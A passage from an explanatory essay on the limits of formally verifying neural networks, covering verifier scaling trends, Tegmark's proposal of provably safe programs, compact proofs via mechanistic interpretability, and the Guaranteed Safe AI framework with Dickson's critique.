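Hardware is also part of the gap. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 would fill more than 40 of the 24 GB GPUs that most competition teams used. If a verifier ran out of memory on it, we would learn nothing about how difficult the proof is. With enough hardware, a program could compute interval bounds for such a model using a small multiple of the compute needed to run it, but those bounds would almost certainly be far too wide to prove anything useful.

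Extrapolating the size of the largest verified network doesn't predict how many questions a verifier would decide, since the record depends on the easiest property that anyone chose to check. The extrapolation also depends on which years are used. In 2017 the ACAS Xu networks had 13,000 parameters each, and by 2022 some tools could analyse VGGNet16, which is about 10,000 times larger. At that rate, verifiers would reach a trillion parameters in about 2027. But VGGNet16 was still the largest network in the competition in 2026, so a line through the years since 2022 would never reach a trillion.

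Fitting the undecided rate itself has other problems. The rate can't exceed 100%, so a network just out of reach looks the same as one that is hopelessly out of reach. Running times contain more information, but even they can be ambiguous over a narrow range of sizes. Suppose a verifier needs 10 seconds for a network with 1,000 neurons and 80 seconds for one with 2,000. Two simple growth laws fit both points:

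| Neurons | Time if it grows with the cube of size | Time if every 1,000 neurons multiply it by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 s | 10 s |
| 2,000 | 80 s | 80 s |
| 4,000 | 640 s | 5,120 s |
| 1 million | about 300 years | about 10⁹⁰³ s |

With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the network with 4,000 neurons would be undecided under the exponential law but decided under the other. A single timeout couldn't confirm the exponential law, though, because an unusually hard network would also time out.

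A controlled experiment that tested several networks at each size and recorded how long each proof took could give better evidence. It could support a forecast for somewhat larger networks of the same kind. It could also show whether a new technique slows the growth of running time with network size or only divides every running time by a constant, a difference that matters much more for large networks.

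Such a fit would describe only the verifiers and training methods in the experiment, so it could not show that sound verification has reached a limit. A flat trend would not prove that there is no limit, either. The share of LipNeXt's correct predictions that lacked a certificate barely changed over a sixteenfold increase in size, but that does not guarantee it would stay flat over a further 500-fold increase.

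### Proving something other than the whole network

Some researchers accept that we may remain unable to verify large networks and propose verifying something else. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants powerful networks to write ordinary programs along with proofs that the programs meet a specification. People would then deploy the verified programs instead of the networks. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it is easy. Tegmark writes in *Provably Safe AI* that a proof checker is about 300 lines of Python.

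Tegmark reports that AI systems could prove existing code correct in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When they had to write both the program and the proof, they succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Newer models can probably do better.

An undecided verdict matters much less with this approach, because if a proof fails, the AI system can rewrite the program to make it easier to prove, whereas a verifier has to take a trained network as it is. Nobody yet knows how much of a network's ability such programs can capture. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows as AI systems become more intelligent. That seems plausible for navigation or encryption, where people already write the algorithms by hand. It is less obvious for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, where the best systems have been trained networks for over a decade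 and nobody has a complete specification for a program to meet.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs about the network itself in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible inputs. With four numbers from 0 to 63, running the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes a long time. To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out how the network finds the largest number and used that explanation to cover many inputs at once.

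Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but for a given proof length, a more faithful explanation of the network gave a tighter bound. Much of the looseness came from small parts of the weights that had no apparent structure. The proofs had to use the worst case for each part, and the resulting errors compounded, much as interval bounds widen from layer to layer.

Large language models would need extremely compact proofs. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible inputs of 200 tokens, too many to check one by one. Finding a compact proof depends partly on understanding how the model works. Useful proofs may exist for large models if simple mechanisms explain most of their behaviour. A short proof would probably give only a weak bound if much of the behaviour depends on millions of small, unstructured effects.

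### When there is no property to prove

All of these approaches need a formal property. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues divide the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a yes or no. The proof can also cover a plan or smaller controller that a large model produces, instead of every weight of the model itself.

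Andrew Dickson objects to the first two parts in the 2024 essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". A proof applies to a mathematical model, and its conclusion holds in the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that nobody can model or measure in enough detail. This objection doesn't depend on the size of the network, and would apply even if a verifier could decide every question about a trillion-parameter model in a second.

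The objection is strong for broad claims, such as a proof that an AI system will never cause a catastrophe, but weaker for narrow ones. For example, an engineer can define what an aircraft's collision-avoidance network must never advise, and a proof that it never gives that advice removes one source of accidents, even though it doesn't cover a broken sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues also don't claim that the world model will be perfect, and they propose making its assumptions explicit so that people can examine them.

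An undecided verdict is a different problem from the lack of a formal property to verify. "No change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters this image's class" is a precise statement, and a verifier that can't decide it has failed to find a proof. "This model's answers are honest" has no accepted mathematical definition, so it can't be given to a verifier or counted in the undecided rate. Faster verifiers would help with the image, but they wouldn't help with honesty until someone found a formal property that captured enough of it to be worth proving.
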